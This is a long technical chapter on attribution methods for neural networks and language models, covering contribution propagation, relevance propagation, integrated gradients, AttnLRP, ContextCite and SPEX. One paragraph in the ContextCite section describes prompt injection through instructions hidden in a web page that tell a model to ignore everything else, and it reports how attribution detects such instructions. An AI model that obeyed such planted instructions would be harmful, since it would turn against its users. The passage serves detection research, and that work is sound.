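The second input's contribution of 0.54 is hard to defend. The unit's response is exp(−1) = 0.37. If this response goes straight to the classifier, a contribution of 2 means that its weight is 5.44. If the second input had also matched its target, the response would have been 1 and the contribution 5.44. The mismatch therefore lowered the score by 3.44, but the input that caused it gets a positive contribution.

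The rule doesn't compare the input's actual distance from the target with any other distance. One could say that the input's distance of 1 helped compared with a distance of 2, which would have cut the unit's contribution by 1.90, to 0.10, but the input gets 0.54 whether its usual distance is 0 or 2. Since a share can't be negative, an input to a radial unit can't get credit of the opposite sign to the unit's own contribution, however much it reduced the response.

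The rule also doesn't account for how good the match is overall. If both inputs are on target, the unit contributes 5.44 and each input gets 2.72. If both are at a distance of 2, the response is only exp(−8) = 0.0003, and the inputs evenly split a contribution of about 0.002. This is too small to affect the totals much, but both inputs still get positive contributions even though they kept the unit's response close to zero.

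The log of the radial unit's response is −β times the sum of the squared distances, so the inputs contribute additively to it. In the first example, the input that matches its target contributes 0 and the other contributes −1, which is the entire shortfall. These contributions describe the mismatch correctly, but the next layer receives the response rather than its logarithm, the same problem as with a saturated hidden unit in a perceptron.

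In the actual network, the radial rule makes little difference to the S2 units. Each has 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 inputs, and Landecker and colleagues scaved both the input vector and the stored pattern to length 1. Since the inputs are never negative, the squared distances can add up to at most 2, or an average of about 0.005 per input. With β = 5, most closeness factors are therefore close to 1. No input can get more than 3% above an equal share, and at most 14 of the 392 can get less than half an equal share. At this layer, the method identifies the patch that matched a pattern, a square about 43 pixels wide, but hardly distinguishes the parts of the patch that matched well from those that matched badly.

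### One place takes all

The maximum rule, by contrast, concentrates the credit. Suppose a stored pattern has a weight of 2, and the two best matches in an image have responses of 0.90 and 0.89. The better match gets the whole contribution of 1.8 and the other gets nothing. But if we covered the better match without disturbing the other, the score would fall by only 0.02. Each C2 unit takes the maximum of 4,096 responses (32 × 32 positions at four scales), so near ties are likely in an image with a repeated pattern, such as a dalmatian's spots. A tiny change to the image could then move the credit to a different part of the dog with almost no change in the score.

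When two inputs tie exactly, the rule works better than removing one input at a time, because it splits the credit equally between them, while removal would give neither any credit.

The linear rule can't count the absence of a feature as evidence for another class, because it measures each feature from zero. Radial responses are always positive, so a feature's contribution always has the same sign as its weight. Suppose a pattern found mostly on dalmatians has a weight of −3, where negative scores mean "dalmatian" and positive scores mean "chair". Its usual response is 0.6, but in a photograph of a chair it is 0.2. The rule gives a contribution of −3 × 0.2 = −0.6, which is weak evidence for a dalmatian. Measured from the usual response, the contribution is −3 × (0.2 − 0.6) = +1.2, which is evidence for a chair.

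### Shares that can be negative

In his dissertation the following year, Landecker dropped the requirement that shares lie between 0 and 1. If a unit's value V is a sum of terms, one per input, each input's share is its term divided by V. For V = 3 − 1 = 2, the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. If the unit contributes 2, the inputs get 3 and −1, so the input that lowered the sum now gets a negative contribution.

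If every unit in a network is linear, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixels, and each pixel's contribution is its term in that sum. The new definition also allowed Landecker to prove that dividing the score layer by layer gives exactly these contributions. The shares are undefined when V is 0, but this does not affect the result because V cancels out of the calculation in a linear network.

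The proof also covers networks of linear and maximum units. Once we know which input was largest at each maximum unit, the network is linear for that image. A pixel's contribution is then its value multiplied by the derivative of the score, so the method uses the derivatives that Landecker had rejected as explanations by themselves. A pixel with the value 0 therefore always gets a contribution of 0. If 0 stands for black, a black pixel gets no credit even when the network detected its blackness.

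The proof does not cover HMAX. Landecker kept the 2013 rule for radial units and acknowledges that it "formally falls outside of the guarantees", because the rule explains a non-additive function as a sum of contributions. *RUDDER* (2018) calls layer-wise relevance propagation, a later method for deep networks, an extension of contribution propagation. That method requires the same choice of rule at every nonlinear unit.

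Non-negative shares become a bigger problem as networks get deeper. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) shows that multiplying many layers of non-negative shares tends to produce a matrix of rank 1. In contribution propagation, every top-level feature would then divide its contribution among the pixels in the same proportions. Evidence for and against a class would be assigned to the same pixels, and every pixel's contribution would have the same sign as the total score. This is not a serious concern in HMAX, because it has only two radial layers and its maximum rule assigns each feature's contribution to that feature's own part of the image.

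### A test with a known answer

Landecker and colleagues first tried the method on a task simple enough that they knew what the explanation should be. Each training image showed either an L or an inverted L on a noisy background, at a random position and rotated by up to 5 degrees. The network had only two S2 patterns, copied from the corners of the two shapes. They trained the classifier on ten images of each shape.

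The test images contained nine different shapes, including both an L and an inverted L. Neither class was correct, and all the scores were close to zero. In the explanation, red pixels, which contributed towards "L", surrounded the L, and blue pixels, which contributed towards "inverted L", surrounded the inverted L. Their total contributions were nearly equal. This explains the undecided score well because it shows strong evidence for both classes rather than a lack of evidence.

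This test of the method is less demanding than it looks. The network had one top-level feature for each shape, and the maximum rule traces each feature to the place that matched it best. If the network found the right shapes, the colours would therefore fall on them whichever rule divided the credit within the patch, even one that gave every input an equal share. The test supports tracing credit through the maximum units, but not the radial rule.

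The check was also visual, and a map can look right without depending much on what the network learned. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) examines related backward methods that filter out negative contributions, and describes their maps as easy to interpret but insensitive to randomising the network's parameters. Landecker and colleagues could have covered the L in a test image and compared the fall in the score with the contribution of its pixels. The two would not match exactly, because the maximum operation would select the next-best match once the L was covered.

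Landecker repeated the test with a network of linear and maximum units that had to tell a ∨ from a ∧. The colours again fell on the right shapes, but in uneven blotches. The more convincing of his two explanations is that many S1 units are assigned no contribution because they were not the largest in their neighbourhood. The other is that C1 units with nine parents have more chances to contribute than those with only four. This can't explain much, because each shape had a single top-level feature, and the maximum rule assigns that feature's contribution to only one of those parents. Under either explanation, a bright blotch on part of a shape doesn't mean that the network relied on that part more than on the rest.

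### Chairs, dalmatians and their backgrounds

The second experiment used photographs from Caltech101, a standard collection for testing object recognition. Landecker and colleagues took 60 photographs of chairs and 60 of dalmatians, trained on half of each and tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. The network averaged 94% accuracy on the test images, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between splits. Accuracy was 93% with the classifier's constant restored, so leaving it out had not reduced accuracy.

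Some explanations highlighted the object, as one would hope, with blue on the dog or red on the chair. In others, the background contributed most. One dalmatian had a pattern much like its coat behind it, which makes the mistake easy to understand. In a photograph of a chair, the background counted strongly towards "chair" for no reason that Landecker and colleagues could see. After looking through the 60 test images, they judged that the background had contributed more than the object in 5 of the correct classifications.

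They call this a "subjective visual inspection" and had no numerical criterion for when the background outweighs the object, so the figure is only a rough estimate. The network's broad patches also make the boundary uncertain, because a patch that matches a chair's outline includes some of the wall behind it, and the radial rule gives the wall nearly as much credit per input as the chair. Even if all 60 judgments were correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 18%. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) credit Landecker and colleagues with proposing the backward approach. They also describe how later researchers replaced the inspection with a calculation that compares the total contribution inside a box around the object with the total for the rest of the image.

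Landecker and colleagues also edited a photograph to contain both a dalmatian and a chair. The network classified it as a dalmatian, and the explanation showed some evidence for a chair on the right-hand side, outweighed by stronger evidence from the dog. They report only the explanation, not the network's scores with and without the chair. Comparing those scores would have tested whether adding the chair changed the score by about as much as its pixels' contributions implied.

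The experiment is more persuasive as a warning about the data. Researchers often used Caltech101 with 30 training images per class, as Landecker and colleagues did, to measure how well a system recognises objects. If backgrounds can reveal an object's class, a high score partly measures something other than object recognition. A map of approximate contributions is enough to make an analyst suspicious of a benchmark if it shows which parts of the images to examine.

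In his dissertation, Landecker applied the method to AnimalDB, a set of 1,200 photographs, half of which contain an animal. His network classified 78% of the test images correctly, close to the 80% that Serre and colleagues had achieved. People who see such photographs very briefly do about as well, so some researchers had taken HMAX's accuracy as evidence that it works like the visual cortex. For some correctly classified animal photographs, however, the largest contributions came from the background. When Landecker looked at the photographs again, he noticed that many of those with animals had blurred backgrounds, while those without animals tended to be sharp throughout. He suspected that the network was using this difference.

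A network that relied on blur could match people's accuracy without recognising animals as they do. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* provides some independent evidence of such a difference, since HMAX was clearly better at classifying scenes than objects, unlike the human participants. That fits with a reliance on backgrounds but doesn't show that HMAX used blur. A direct test would be to blur the backgrounds of the photographs without animals and count how many the network then classifies as containing an animal.

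## Contributions in deep networks and language models

Contribution propagation needed a separate rule for each kind of unit in one family of image networks. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out the backward approach for layered networks in general. Methods for today's language models still build on their rules. Analysts also use removal on language models, where the features are words, sentences or retrieved documents and can be removed by deleting text.

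### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues call a unit's contribution its relevance, R. As in contribution propagation, the contributions in every layer must add up to the same total, the output. Bach and colleagues call this the conservation rule:

f(x) = Σ R (last layer) = … = Σ R (inputs).

Shares that are never negative can satisfy this rule too, but they hide which inputs worked against a unit. The basic rule keeps the signs. Suppose unit j receives the amount zij = xi · wij from each unit i below it. It adds these amounts and a constant to get zj, and then applies its activation function. The rule is

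amount passed from j down to i = (zij / zj) · Rj.

The activation function affects the size of Rj but not how the unit divides it.

As an example, take a network with inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 and two rectifier units, which leave a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

h1 = max(0, 2x1 − x2) = 3

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2) = 3

f = 2h1 − h2 = 3

The hidden units contribute 6 and −3 to the output, and pass these amounts down as follows.

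| | To x1 | To x2 |
|---|---|---|
| From h1 (contribution 6) | 4/3 × 6 = 8 | −1/3 × 6 = −2 |
| From h2 (contribution −3) | 2/3 × −3 = −2 | 1/3 × −3 = −1 |
| Total | 6 | −3 |

If we divided each unit's contribution in proportion to the absolute values of the amounts it received, h1 would pass down 4.8 and 1.2, and the totals would be 2.8 and 0.2. But the total for x2 should not be positive, because x2 lowered the unit that supports the score and raised the unit that counts against it. Landecker's dissertation had already allowed negative shares in linear units, and Bach and colleagues also use them for units with curved activation functions.

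The rule becomes unstable when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a contribution of 1 receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another, so zj is 0.1. The inputs then get 30 and −29. To prevent this, Bach and colleagues move the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε:

amount passed down = zij / (zj + ε · sign of zj) · Rj.

With ε = 0.1, the inputs get 15 and −14.5. These add up to only 0.5, so the stabiliser absorbs half of the unit's contribution. A unit's constant also absorbs a share, unless the analyst redistributes that share among the inputs.

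Another rule from Bach and colleagues avoids the loss of contribution that a stabiliser causes. It divides a fraction α of the unit's contribution among the inputs that raised its sum and a fraction β among those that lowered it, where α + β = 1. In the example, h1 has a contribution of 6, and x1 raised its sum while x2 lowered it. With α = 2 and β = −1, x1 gets 12 and x2 gets −6. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 6 and 0. With α = β = 1/2, which Bach and colleagues use as an illustration, they get 3 each, so x2 gets a positive contribution even though it lowered the sum. All of these choices satisfy the conservation rule, so the analyst needs some other reason to choose between them.

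Signed contributions can still be informative. Bach and colleagues explained a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.25% accuracy. For an image of a 2, the lower part of the digit counted towards both "2" and "6", while the arc at the top counted strongly against "6". In an older kind of photograph classifier, blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane", and the tails of the planes consistently counted against it. Landecker and colleagues found a similar effect of backgrounds in their photographs of chairs.

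### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, return to derivatives, but don't rely on the derivative at the input alone. They choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image, and average the derivatives along the straight line from x′ to x:

contribution of feature i = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi at x′ + α(x − x′) dα.

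This solves the problem of the saturated unit sigmoid(4x1 + 4x2 − 2), whose derivatives are close to zero at (1, 1). The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the steep part of the curve, so each input gets 0.439. Together they get 0.878, which is how much the output falls when both are off. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′). Between 20 and 300 points along the line are usually enough to get within 5% of this total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

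Sundararajan and colleagues also made a demand that became a standard test of explanation methods, called implementation invariance. Two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same explanations, however they compute that output. Their example uses these two networks, where relu(z) means max(0, z):

first network: relu( relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2) )

second network: relu( relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2) )

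The networks differ internally when x1 is less than 1, but both then output 0, so their outputs always agree. At (3, 1), both output 1. The table compares integrated gradients, from a baseline of (0, 0), with a layer rule that gives the constants no share.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, either network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer rule, first network | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Layer rule, second network | 2 | −1 |

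The first network adds the constant −1 at the output unit, so both inputs share its effect. The second adds it at a hidden unit whose only input is x1.

The violation comes from how the rule treats constants. If constants keep their own share, as in the basic rule, x1 gets 3, x2 gets −1 and the constant gets −1 in both networks. Without a stabiliser, the basic rule always gives each input of a rectifier network its value times its derivative, and this product doesn't depend on how the function is written. But the inputs' contributions then add up to 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients gives the same contributions for both networks, and they add up to the correct total.

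Training can end with different weights that compute the same function, and which weights it finds may depend only on the random starting point. This is the argument for requiring explanations to ignore such differences. Whether they should depends on the question. The differences are irrelevant to an analyst who asks which inputs mattered, but not to one who asks how the model reached its answer, because that explanation involves implementation details such as paths through a Bayesian network or hidden units in a perceptron. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that meet the requirement. This is true of SHAP in general, but not of the usual form of TreeSHAP.

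Two methods can both meet the demand and still divide the credit differently. For min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 all the credit, because x1 is the smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either is "somewhat subjective". They suspect that the Shapley value has a problem because it mixes parts of the input with parts of the baseline, and the network may never have been trained on such combinations. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness in language models, because a point halfway between the list of numbers that represents a word and a list of zeros usually corresponds to no word.

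Integrated gradients revealed faults in two networks. In a network for screening drug molecules, several atoms had identical contributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to a design flaw that made the network treat such atoms alike. Another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, had learned to associate the name "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

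### Backward rules for transformers

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between tokens by giving each one a weighted average of values computed from the others. The weights come from the text too. The network multiplies a "query" from one token by a "key" from each of the others, and a function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

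attention weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output O = AV

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the dimension of each key. The basic rule splits a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights, but in attention both factors of each product depend on the input.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's numbers by their spread, as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the spread as constants. The remaining computation is linear, so the basic rule applies. However, the method gives all the credit in an attention layer to the values and none to the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations also skipped the perceptron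 layers between the attention layers.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules that trace credit through the attention weights as well:

- Products: each of the two factors gets half of the product's contribution.
- Softmax: if si is the weight that token i received, zi is the number from which softmax computed it and Ri is the weight's contribution, then zi gets zi · (Ri − si · ΣR).
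- Normalisation: each number's contribution passes through unchanged.

The softmax rule loses some of the contribution by design. Softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even if all the zi are zero, so part of the attention is a default that no input caused. For example, suppose two tokens have z values of 2 and 0, and so weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a contribution of 1 and the second has none, the first token's z gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the default gets the remaining 0.76. For normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues avoid a similar approximation because it would leave less than 1% of the contribution for the tokens.

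The rules were tested by deleting parts of the input in order of their contributions. A rule scores higher if deleting the most important parts quickly lowers the model's confidence and deleting the least important parts does not.

| Method | Image transformer | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times derivative | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
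| Attention weights combined with derivatives | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP had the highest score in every column. For the image transformer, most of its advantage over CP-LRP came from a less noisy rule for the linear layers, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06 when applied there too. The new attention rules added only another 0.13. They made a bigger difference in the language models, especially Mixtral, which uses additional softmax functions to route tokens to specialised parts of the network. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, the token with the largest contribution lay within the marked answer 96% of the time with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. This comparison assumes that the model used only the marked words, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

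AttnLRP's main attraction is that it needs little computation. It takes about as much as one backward pass for a text of any length, whereas removing tokens one at a time requires running the model once per token. Kernel SHAP needed too much computation to include in the tests on the larger language models.

Giving each factor half makes the contributions depend on the order in which the network multiplies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), which is 24. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, the contributions are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. Splitting the product in one step gives 8 each, which is also the Shapley value from a baseline of zero, but a network rarely multiplies three numbers in one step. The paper also tests the effect on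 real data, using a small attention network without softmax trained on handwritten digits. Computing the network's products in two different orders gave the same outputs, but the two sets of AttnLRP contributions had a correlation of only 0.79.

You, Zeng and colleagues also compared both methods with one-at-a-time removal in BERT, an older language model. On short film reviews, the correlation with removal was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. They conclude that tracing credit through softmax is a major source of error. But removing one word at a time is a poor standard when several words support the same verdict. When they deleted words from longer reviews in order of importance, the order from one-at-a-time removal scored 3.14, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. A low correlation with removal may therefore mean that a backward method identifies important words that removal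 misses. The simpler CP-LRP is a serious competitor to AttnLRP, since it scored higher on the longer reviews and only slightly lower on the short ones (0.79 against 0.83).

Later work has extended the rules to more parts of the network and to new uses. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier methods lost some of the contribution because they ignored positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents word order. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to the basic operations that software already records for computing derivatives, so analysts don't have to adapt the method to each new architecture. Explanations then depend even more on how a program is written, so the problem with x1·x2·x3 is likely to persist. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a fast version of AttnLRP on forecasting models and averages the absolute contributions over many cases.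 The averages show which inputs matter to the forecasts, but not whether each input raises or lowers them.

### Deleting sentences from a language model's context

Backward rules need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private. Removal needs only the model's outputs, and it suits language models well because they accept texts of varying length. When an analyst deletes a sentence, the model runs on the remaining text, which gives no sign that anything is missing. This resembles removing a finding from a Bayesian network, except that the language model doesn't average over what the missing sentence might have said.

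Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use deletion to find out which parts of a supplied text led a model to make a statement. They keep the statement fixed and measure how probable the model finds it as the text changes:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sources, with every set equally likely, and compute the probability that the model would produce the same statement from the rest.
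3. Convert the probability to log odds.
4. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, fit a linear model with one weight per source, using a method (the lasso) that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the contributions.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to show that two of the text's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. Thirty-two measurements cannot normally determine 98 weights, but they were enough here because nearly all the weights were zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found this to be common in summaries and answers to questions. A statement that drew a little on every sentence would need many more runs.

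Deleting random sets also helps when information is repeated. Suppose two documents state the same fact, and the log odds of the answer are 4 if the model sees at least one of them and 0 if it sees neither. Removing one document at a time gives both a score of zero. A linear fit to all four combinations gives each a weight of 2, before the lasso shrinks the weights.

The citations a language model writes should support its statements, whereas these contributions show what caused the model to write those statements. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence gets a large contribution even though it doesn't support what the model wrote, so a reader can find the mistake. If the model relied on what it had learned in training, no sentence should get a large contribution.

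Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed one-at-a-time removal, derivatives, attention weights and text similarity at finding the sentences that mattered. One-at-a-time removal always finds the single sentence whose deletion matters most, because it measures the effect of each deletion, but it needs a run for every sentence. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite in one model and poorly in the other. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal, for instance by running a smaller model in place of the original, though smaller models give less faithful results.

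The most useful application may be security. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a language model will read, such as an order to ignore everything else. When such an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Showing a model only the most influential sentences also helped it check its own answers. Some of this improvement may come from having less to read, since the comparison was with the full text.

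### Interactions among hundreds of words

A linear model can't represent the two duplicate documents exactly. The fit predicts log odds of 5 with both documents, 3 with one and 1 with neither, but the true values are 4, 4 and 0. Interactions of this kind are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" each a positive contribution, but the two words are positive only as a pair.

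Testing every group of words is not practical, since 100 words contain more than 75 million groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups usually matter. It writes the output as a sum of one term per group:

f = Σ F(group) · (+1 or −1),

where the sign is plus if an even number of the group's words are missing and minus if the number is odd. For an idealised version of the example, suppose the model's score is +1 if "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and −1 if only one is missing. The whole function is then a single term, F(never, fails) = 1, and both single-word terms are zero.

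To find the large terms, SPEX replaces sets of words with a blank symbol, choosing the sets so that the terms collect in a small number of totals. Because large terms are rare, many totals contain only one large term. SPEX then changes the sets systematically, which reverses the sign of some terms and not others. The pattern of reversals identifies the words in the group, and SPEX uses an error-correcting code so that a few misleading results don't make the answer wrong.

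The number of runs SPEX needs is roughly 3,840 times the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 raises it by only half. But the number is already high at 100 features, about 20,000 according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

ProxySPEX reduces this to about a tenth. When a large group of features matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one feature from an important group were also important. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because each branch adds one feature to those above it. ProxySPEX therefore deletes random sets of features, trains a collection of trees to predict the model's output, and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe what the trees had learned.

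| Method | Runs of the model for about 100 features | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1 or 2, plus a backward pass | One number per token |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | One number per source |
| One-at-a-time removal | 100 | One number per feature |
| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 | Features and interactions |
| SPEX | About 20,000 | Features and interactions |

Both papers measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random features are missing. SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that give one number per feature, and ProxySPEX did 15% to 25% better than the kind of linear fit that ContextCite uses. The linear fit stopped improving with more runs, while ProxySPEX kept getting better, which is good evidence that the interactions are real. SHAP did worse on this measure than predicting the average output every time. This is only weak evidence against SHAP,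 because Shapley values are meant to divide credit among features, not to predict the output when half the text is missing.

In one case, interactions between words pointed to a cause of a model's error that the contributions of single words did not make clear. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull it, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative contributions to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction between these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised the original puzzle. This is plausible and they could test it by describing the same situation without the familiar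 words.

SPEX fails if many groups matter at once, and ProxySPEX does badly if an important group has no important smaller groups within it. The idealised "never fails" example is such a case, because the two words have an effect together but neither has one alone. Both papers also acknowledge that long lists of interactions are hard to read.

### From inputs to internal features

A feature can also be an internal part of the model. Butler and colleagues treated attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, as features of a Llama model and removed sets of them. Accounting for interactions between heads helped the researchers choose which ones to remove while keeping the model accurate on history questions. AttnLRP also assigns contributions to internal units as it works back to the inputs. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", it identified a unit that responded to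 text about cold places. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that unit off and strongly amplified another that responded to sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The experiment shows that these units can change the answer, but because it changed both at once, it doesn't show how much the first one had contributed.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its contribution hard to interpret. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use learned features instead. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's perceptron layers in which only a few of its many features are active at a time. Many of these features respond to one recognisable idea. For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights and normalisation fixed, much as CP-LRP does. Each feature's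 direct effect on a later one is then its activation times a fixed weight, and the graph shows these effects as links from the tokens to the answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those of another state changed the answer to that state's capital, confirming that the model used this intermediate step. Such features give a language model something like the named intermediate variables of a Bayesian network. But because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Whatever the substitute fails to reproduce appears in the graph as an unexplained error. The researchers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts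 they tried.

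## What each method's numbers say about a prediction

INSITE, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation can rank different features as most important to the same prediction without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces much of this disagreement to three choices: how a method removes a feature, which output it measures, and how it summarises the effects of many removals. The paper uses these choices to describe 26 methods. INSITE and the early methods for neural networks are not among them, but the same choices help to compare those too.

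### Three choices

A method can remove a feature by setting it to zero, averaging the model's output over other values, or training a separate model without it. Covert and colleagues require that the result not depend on the removed value, but two popular techniques don't meet this requirement. In tabular data, LIME replaces a value with a different one, so the replacement still carries information about the original. Blurring part of a photograph also preserves some information, because large shapes such as mountains can remain visible.

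Most methods measure a feature's effect on the prediction, but an analyst can measure its effect on the model's error instead. Suppose a healthy patient's cough raises the predicted probability of illness from 0.5 to 0.8. The cough contributes +0.3 to the prediction, but it lowers the log probability of the correct answer by 1.32 bits. INSITE's cost of omission instead compares whole distributions, as do L2X and REAL-X, two later methods for picking out a few important features.

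Feature contributions differ in how much of an interaction they include. If all four input combinations are equally likely, the logical AND's output of 1 at (1, 1) splits into four parts of 1/4, which are a constant, an effect for each feature and their interaction. Adding a feature while the other is unknown gives it a contribution of 1/4, which excludes the interaction. Removing a feature while the other is known gives it 1/2, which includes the whole interaction. The Shapley value is 3/8, which includes half of it. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) makes a similar distinction between pure, partial and full effects.

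Covert and colleagues also show that all of these summaries are linear fits like LIME's, with different weights on the subsets of features. If only the full set and the sets missing one feature have nonzero weight, the fit gives the one-at-a-time scores. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power and averages a feature's effect over all subsets instead of all orders. ContextCite samples every set with equal probability, so with enough samples it would give Banzhaf values if the lasso did not shrink them. Banzhaf values need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. At (0, 0, 1) in the problem C = A1 AND (A2 = A3), they total −5/16, but the difference is −1/4.

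The table compares the main methods. A "run" is one evaluation of the model, and n is the number of features.

| Method | Removal | Output measured | Summary | Do the numbers add up to the output or its change? | Does it use the model's interior? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSITE, one-way | Conditional, exact | Target's whole distribution | One at a time | No | Only to find paths | n + 1 runs |
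| Evidence flows (Almond and colleagues) | None | Log odds | Evidence followed link by link | Yes, but the split depends on the order of entry | Yes | One pass through a tree |
| Vaughn's ranking | None | Score, through the hidden units | Ranked inputs | No | Yes | One run |
| Causal importance (Féraud and Clérot) | Moves a feature between chosen values | Prediction | One at a time | No | Only to group cases | A few runs per feature |
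| Explanation vectors (Baehrens and colleagues) | None | Probability | Derivatives | No | Needs derivatives or an imitation of the model | One set of derivatives |
| EXPLAIN | Marginal | Probability, information or log odds | One at a time | Only for additive models | No | One run per replacement value |
| IME (Štrumbelj and Kononenko), Kernel SHAP | Marginal | Prediction | Shapley value | Yes | No | 2ⁿ subsets, or a sample |
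| Probabilistic radial basis function network | Conditional, exact | Probability or log odds | One at a time, or Shapley value | With Shapley values | Yes | n or 2ⁿ short sums |
| Contextual importance (Främling) | Varies a feature over its range | Prediction | Size of the range | No | No | 100 runs per feature by default |
| LIME | Switches off parts or replaces values | Prediction | Linear fit | Not in general | No | One run per sample |
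| Contribution propagation | None | Classifier's score | Backward shares | Yes | Yes | One run and one backward pass |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | None | Score | Backward shares | Yes, apart from what constants, stabilisers and softmax absorb | Yes | One run and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Moves all features from a baseline | Output | Averaged derivatives | Yes | Needs derivatives | Usually 20 to 300 sets of derivatives |
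| ContextCite | Deletes text | Log odds of a statement | Linear fit | Not in general | No | 32 to 256 runs |
| ProxySPEX | Deletes text | Output | Effects of features and groups | Approximately | No | About 2,000 runs for 100 features |

Methods are easiest to compare when they differ in few ways. If EXPLAIN and IME use the same scale and replacement values but give different contributions for a case, the features must interact. Differences between INSITE and EXPLAIN are harder to interpret because they could come from how each method removes a feature or from which output it measures.

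The user's question should decide which method to use. A doctor asking whether a test was worth doing, given everything else already known, needs a method that removes one feature at a time, conditional on the rest. A lender who has to explain an entire score needs numbers that add up, while an applicant may care more about how far each feature could still move the score. An engineer looking for a fault inside a network needs a method that uses the network's internals.

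### Should removal respect correlations?

Marginal and conditional removal have caused the most argument. The literature often calls them interventional and observational. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but calculated it with marginal removal, an approximation that is exact if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the approximation was right and the definition was wrong. Their argument has three premises:

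1. The explanation is about the algorithm's output, not about the outcome in the world.
2. The algorithm's inputs cause its output, and an analyst can set one input without changing the others.
3. To measure an input's contribution, the analyst should set it and let the remaining inputs vary as they normally do.

Marginal removal follows because setting one input gives no information about the others. The second premise is true of any program. In real life, income and tax payments rise together, but a programmer can change the income input without changing the tax input.

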